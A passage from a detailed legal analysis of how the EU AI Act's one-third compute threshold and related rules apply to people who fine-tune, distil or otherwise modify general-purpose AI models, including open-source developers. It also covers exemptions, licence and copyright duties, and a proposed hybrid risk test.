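The European Commission removed the rule from the section on modifiers, and the final version of that section discusses only original models that already have systemic risk. Part of the rule remains in annex A.1, which includes in the cumulative total the compute used to produce any existing parameters a developer starts from. Every fine-tune starts from existing parameters, so the modified model in the example still has a total of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and would be presumed to have systemic risk.

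But the modifier used only 2%, which is below the one-third threshold, so she is not the modified model's provider. The original developer's own model remains below the limit. Most naturally read, the rules require nobody to assess the modified model, which is the gap the AI Office had wanted to close. This gap exists only if the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If it used less, a modifier can bring the total past 10^25 only by adding more than a third of the original compute, which makes her a provider anyway. Under the annex's counting method, she would then probably have the systemic-risk duties too, so the sum rule in effect still applies to her.

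### Several modifications in a row

Developers often improve open models in steps. Suppose a team takes the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and publishes four updates, each after training on another 1.5 trillion tokens. Each update uses 10% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, but the four together use 40%.

The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add together the compute from successive modifications. It advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life and the Act counts compute cumulatively for systemic risk. This is sound advice for a single team, because if each update counted separately, anyone could avoid the threshold by releasing updates more often.

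The outcome is less clear if four different people make the four updates, each building on the last. If each compares her work with the model she downloaded, her share is 10% or less and nobody becomes a provider, although the final model has had 40% more training than the first. If the updates add up along the chain, the fourth person becomes a provider because of the other three's work. She may not know how much compute they used, and her duties would cover only her own 1.5 trillion tokens. The first reading is easier to apply and fits the Commission's focus on what each modifier did, but it leaves most of the new data without a public summary. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces continuing uncertainty about modification and provider status to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model. In a chain like this, it is hard to say which model is the original without knowing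 when one model ends and the next begins.

Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, even those it did not make. It suggests that providers use contracts to require reports from modifiers, audit them and restrict what they may change. Developers of open models can hardly do this, because they often don't know who has downloaded the model and, as Orrick warns, they can lose the open-source exemption if their licence restricts modification.

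Orrick also suggests that a modifier who releases a model under her own name may become its provider even if her changes fall below the one-third threshold. If that were right, the threshold would protect few open-source developers, since most publish under their own names. This reading is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which the Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

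### Distillation

In distillation, developers use a large model to train a smaller one, for example on answers the large model has written. FIZ Karlsruhe asked whose compute should count in such cases, citing Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described as existing specifically for this purpose.

The European Commission answered that developers need not count the compute used to train the large model, even towards the cumulative total. For systemic risk, the compute used to generate the answers does count unless the resulting data are public. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 20 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model trains on them. Generation takes 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP and training about 1 × 10^21, together 0.5% of the small model's original compute. The excluded compute from training the large model is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well over a thousand times the combined figure.

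A developer can therefore use distillation to pass on many of a large model's abilities without coming near the one-third threshold. This helps small teams, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule on merging, which counts the compute used for every source model toward the cumulative total. The reason for the difference may be practical, since a merged model, unlike a distilled one, contains the source models' parameters.

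FIZ Karlsruhe proposed treating a distilled model as a derivative of the large model rather than a distinct model. It was answering a question about a developer's own versions. If the idea also applied to outsiders, the large model would count as the original, and the threshold would be a third of its compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider could then train the 8-billion-parameter model on nearly 44 trillion tokens before becoming a provider, instead of 5 trillion.

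## How open-source groups responded to the one-third threshold

On 4 August 2025, two days after the duties for providers began to apply, Hugging Face published a guide to them with Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. The guide explains the one-third threshold to fine-tuners and does not campaign against it. Its six authors include Osborne, who had written Linux Foundation Europe's guide that April. They note that the views are their own, so the guide is not a formal position of any of the three organisations.

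The short advice to fine-tuners is that they might have to comply with providers' duties if they change a model significantly, which "as a rule of thumb" means using more than a third of the base model's training compute. The advice also gives the fallback thresholds and explains that a fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only her own changes. The longer explanation omits the qualification and treats one third as the definition of a significant change, whereas the Commission's own wording makes it only an indicative criterion.

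The authors present the Act as largely good news for open-source developers, because it excludes much research and non-commercial work and lifts some duties from open-source releases. They end by asking readers to share the guide and suggest compliance tools, not to lobby for a different threshold. The July rule set the threshold that Hugging Face's December 2024 guide had lacked, and few of the company's users will reach it. That may explain the calm tone, but the authors never say they consider the threshold right.

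The guide comes with an interactive checker. Developers answer questions about their project, and the checker lists the articles that apply to it. Yacine Jernite, one of the authors, asked for comments on both the guide and the checker in *Feedback thread*, posting as yjernite. One user reported that, for a free open-source model, the checker wrongly listed the two documentation duties that the exemption lifts instead of the two copyright-related duties that remain. Developers may want to compare the checker's answer with the table in the guide.

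Another user thought the guide relied too much on compute. The user presumed that someone who fine-tunes a general model to give medical diagnoses would become a provider, however little compute she used, because a change of purpose can also create a new product under the Blue Guide. This is possible, but the Act covers such cases more directly. Someone who changes an ordinary AI system's purpose to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with separate duties, but does not necessarily become the provider of the underlying model.

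### Mozilla's statement and the first enforcement measures

A week later, Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) welcomed the new duties for large models. Mozilla had long wanted them, so that big AI labs could not leave all the checking to smaller developers further down the chain. The post does not mention the one-third threshold. Its one complaint about the new documents was that the Commission's template for the training-data summary "falls short of expectations in many respects". Mozilla did not list the shortcomings, but it was campaigning for transparency, so it probably wanted the template to require more. Open-source modifiers above the threshold have to fill in the same template, so a more demanding one would give them more work.

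These two texts do not show what the Open Source Initiative, Open Future, OpenForum Europe, the Eclipse Foundation or the French model developer Mistral think of the threshold. None of them co-published the guide, so its calm tone is not evidence that they are satisfied.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first formal requests for information, from August 2026, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Those companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it doesn't answer the second.

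Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so a company that modifies other developers' models could be among them. The copyright requests are more relevant to open-source modifiers, because they concern duties that still apply under an open-source licence.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowing and reports from companies that build on models. The European Commission still calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". As of late November 2026, no action against a modifier appears to have been made public.

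Even if the Commission wanted to pursue modifiers, it would depend heavily on the compute figures they report. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' declarations, including those about compute. The letter is about the most capable models, but a modifier's claim to have used 30% of the original model's compute would also be hard to check.

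### Whether unpaid sharing is a commercial activity

A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold becomes a provider only if they also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. The Act doesn't specify when a free upload counts as commercial, and the July guidelines didn't settle the question for volunteers.

In its answer to the April consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe argued that supplying a model without monetising it should in principle not count as commercial under the AI Act. It cited recitals that take this approach in two related EU laws: the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm from defective products. Under this reading, the cost of compliance would fall on businesses, which can include it in their prices.

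The institute combined this with a broad view of monetisation that includes paid cloud access, support services, paid add-ons and building the model into a product that the developer sells. The argument would therefore greatly help a volunteer who earns nothing from her model, but it would not help a start-up that gives away a fine-tuned model and sells a chatbot based on it.

Hugging Face and its partners cite the same recital of the Cyber Resilience Act but think it probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act. They give more space to the Blue Guide, whose criteria are how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Under this approach, occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities are in principle not commercial, but a non-profit can act commercially if it operates in a business-related context. They conclude that the rule is unlikely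 to cover individual hobbyists and that authorities will probably decide case by case. A single upload by a hobbyist looks fairly safe on these criteria, but a non-profit that releases a new version every month alongside corporate partners looks less safe, even if it never charges anyone.

The Act's open-source exemption is an obstacle to FIZ Karlsruhe's reading. It applies only to models that nobody monetises, and it still leaves their providers with two duties. If unmonetised models were never on the market, nobody would have those duties and this part of the Act would be pointless. But FIZ Karlsruhe's "in principle" allows for exceptions, because a large company that releases a free model to promote its other business could still be acting commercially. The exemption would then be for companies like that, and volunteers would fall outside the Act. This reading is reasonable, but a volunteer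 above the threshold can't be sure it is correct until a court adopts it.

### The research exemption

Some modifiers can avoid the question by relying on the research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The guide describes the exemption more broadly, as covering development "primarily aimed at" releasing a model and its data as a scientific artifact, notably in academic and non-profit settings. A developer with one main purpose and a few lesser ones would meet the guide's version but might not meet the Act's. For example, a university group that trains a model for a paper has a good claim to the exemption, but the claim is weaker if the group also promotes the model to local companies as a basis for their products.

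A research-only licence helps to show that a model's purpose is scientific, but it also disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. If the research exemption did not apply either, the group releasing the model would have all the basic duties of a provider. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, it would have only two of those duties, but companies could use the model commercially, which might make a purely scientific purpose harder to show.

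### Duties and licences above the threshold

An open-source modifier above the threshold still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary for her new data. On the policy, the guide's authors mostly follow the Code of Practice, though she may comply in other ways. Under the Code she would:

- write down a copyright policy and apply it, though she need not publish it
- respect paywalls, robots.txt files and other machine-readable opt-outs when collecting text from the web, and avoid websites on EU lists of copyright infringers
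- take proportionate technical steps to stop the model reproducing protected training content
- state in the model's documentation that users may not use it to infringe copyright
- name a contact for complaints from rights holders

A team that can afford such a long training run can manage most of this. The third item is a poor fit for modifiers, because a modified model may reproduce text that only the original developer used in training. The modifier's duties cover only her modification, so she should have to deal only with her own data, but she may not be able to tell where a passage came from.

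The modifier writes the summary in plain prose using the AI Office's template and publishes it wherever she distributes the model. The template requires the most detail for public datasets, a general description for private ones and less detail for licensed data. Open-source teams mostly use public datasets, so they have to disclose the most, though many already do. If the modifier keeps training a model that is already on the market, she has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

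The modifier also has to link to the original model's summary, which may not exist. Euractiv reports that many developers have published little or nothing about their data, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The modifier can still describe their own data, but readers would then learn about perhaps the last quarter of the training and nothing about the rest.

All this assumes that her licence qualifies for the exemption. According to the guide, Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, should qualify. FIZ Karlsruhe notes that the Act also allows licences that require users to credit the original developer and share their own versions on the same or comparable terms. But Orrick warned that she could lose the exemption if her licence restricts modification.

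The original developer's licence can also restrict how modifiers license their own versions. In the guide, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 is an example of a model without a free and open-source licence. If such a licence requires modifiers to pass on its restrictions, they can't release their version under Apache 2.0. Above the threshold, they would have all the basic duties, including preparing technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there.

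### When the original model has systemic risk

Anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the threshold has all the basic and systemic-risk duties, whatever the licence. The guide could mislead readers about this because one of its summaries says that such modifiers only have to document their specific changes. That limit applies only to the documentation duties.

Under the Code of Practice, the modifier would write a framework for managing risks, develop scenarios of possible harm, test the model against them and reduce the risks she finds. She would also set security goals and monitor the model after its release. If her assessment changed materially, she would have five business days to update her report and notify the authorities. Small companies may use simpler procedures, and the guide recommends free testing tools such as Inspect and LM Evaluation Harness.

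Some of these measures, such as limits on use through an online service, vetting of users and protection against theft, make little sense once anyone can download the model's parameters. A modifier who wanted to publish her version would have to rely on measures that work before release, such as filtering the training data, and persuade the AI Office that they were enough. The Act also lets the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The guide suggests making this argument for very large models built mainly for research.

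They also wrote in August 2025 that no open-source model with systemic risk existed. This claim covered only models with open-source licences, and people could already download at least one very large model that lacked one, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. By the 6PD estimate, someone modifying a model of that size would have to train it on at least 1.4 trillion tokens to use a third of 10^25 FLOP. Volunteers are unlikely to manage this, but a well-funded company or a national research programme could.

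### A test that also looks at consequences

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, an article published online in December 2025, proposes adding a second test to the compute threshold to catch small modifications that make a model more dangerous. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, wrote the article.

They cite research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset changes a model's behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways. One response would be to treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until its developer proves otherwise through extensive testing. Hacker and Holweg consider this too burdensome for people who only adapt someone else's model. Their own proposal has two steps:

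1. The modifier compares her compute with the original's. Above one third she counts as a provider, unless extensive evidence shows that the change was not substantial.
2. Whatever the result, she carries out a "consequence scan", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. It comes from a method engineers use to list possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. If the scan reveals major new risks, she is a provider even if she used very little compute.

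A substantial increase in any risk relevant under the Act would bring the basic duties, while only a change in systemic risk would bring the systemic-risk duties. Hacker and Holweg attribute the one-third rule to the AI Office's consultation document, but that document proposed a fixed limit for modifiers. This error doesn't affect their argument, because they criticise relying on compute alone.

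The table applies both tests to some of their examples, assuming that each modification uses less than a third of the original's compute.

| Modification | One-third threshold | Hybrid test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data | not a provider | generally not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on news reports that contain personal data | not a provider | provider, because the model may invent accusations against real people |
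| Fine-tuning on data known to contain hate speech | not a provider | provider |
| Letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive | not a provider | not a provider |
| Letting a model look up documents at a nuclear oversight agency | not a provider | probably a provider |

The news example would affect many open-source developers, because any large collection of Polish web text contains news reports about named people. The Warsaw researcher could therefore become a provider under the hybrid test after using 1% of the original model's compute. So could almost anyone who adds a language to a model, and many people with much smaller projects. Hacker and Holweg describe the scan as a moderate burden, but judging by this example, the test would cover more open-source developers than the April draft did.

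The duties would also be a poor remedy. An open-source fine-tuner who became a provider because her model spreads hate speech would have to write a copyright policy and summarise her data. Neither would reduce the hate speech, though others might learn about it from the summary. The test makes more sense for models with systemic risk, because their providers must also find and reduce the danger. Hacker and Holweg describe a company that fine-tunes such a model on hate speech with little compute. If that doesn't make the company a provider, neither it nor the original developer has to assess the result.

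Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that a single number is predictable and easy to enforce, and that alternatives such as benchmark scores are crude as well. They also note that the Act's explicit rule on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems, which suggests that legislators wanted most duties for general-purpose models to stay with the original developers. The scan has the same drawback for volunteers as the risk assessment that FIZ Karlsruhe favoured, because they would have to defend to a regulator their view of what counts as a "major" risk.

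Fine-tuners below the threshold may still be liable for harm under product liability or general tort law, as Hacker and Holweg point out, so a high threshold doesn't free a company of all responsibility. The prospect of liability restrains volunteers less, because the recital FIZ Karlsruhe cites would in principle keep unmonetised models outside the Product Liability Directive too.

Hacker and Holweg would also treat anyone who puts their own brand on a general-purpose model as its provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. They think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. Many open-source developers would therefore have to rename their models to keep benefiting from the threshold. This reading conflicts with the guidelines in the same way as Orrick's similar suggestion.
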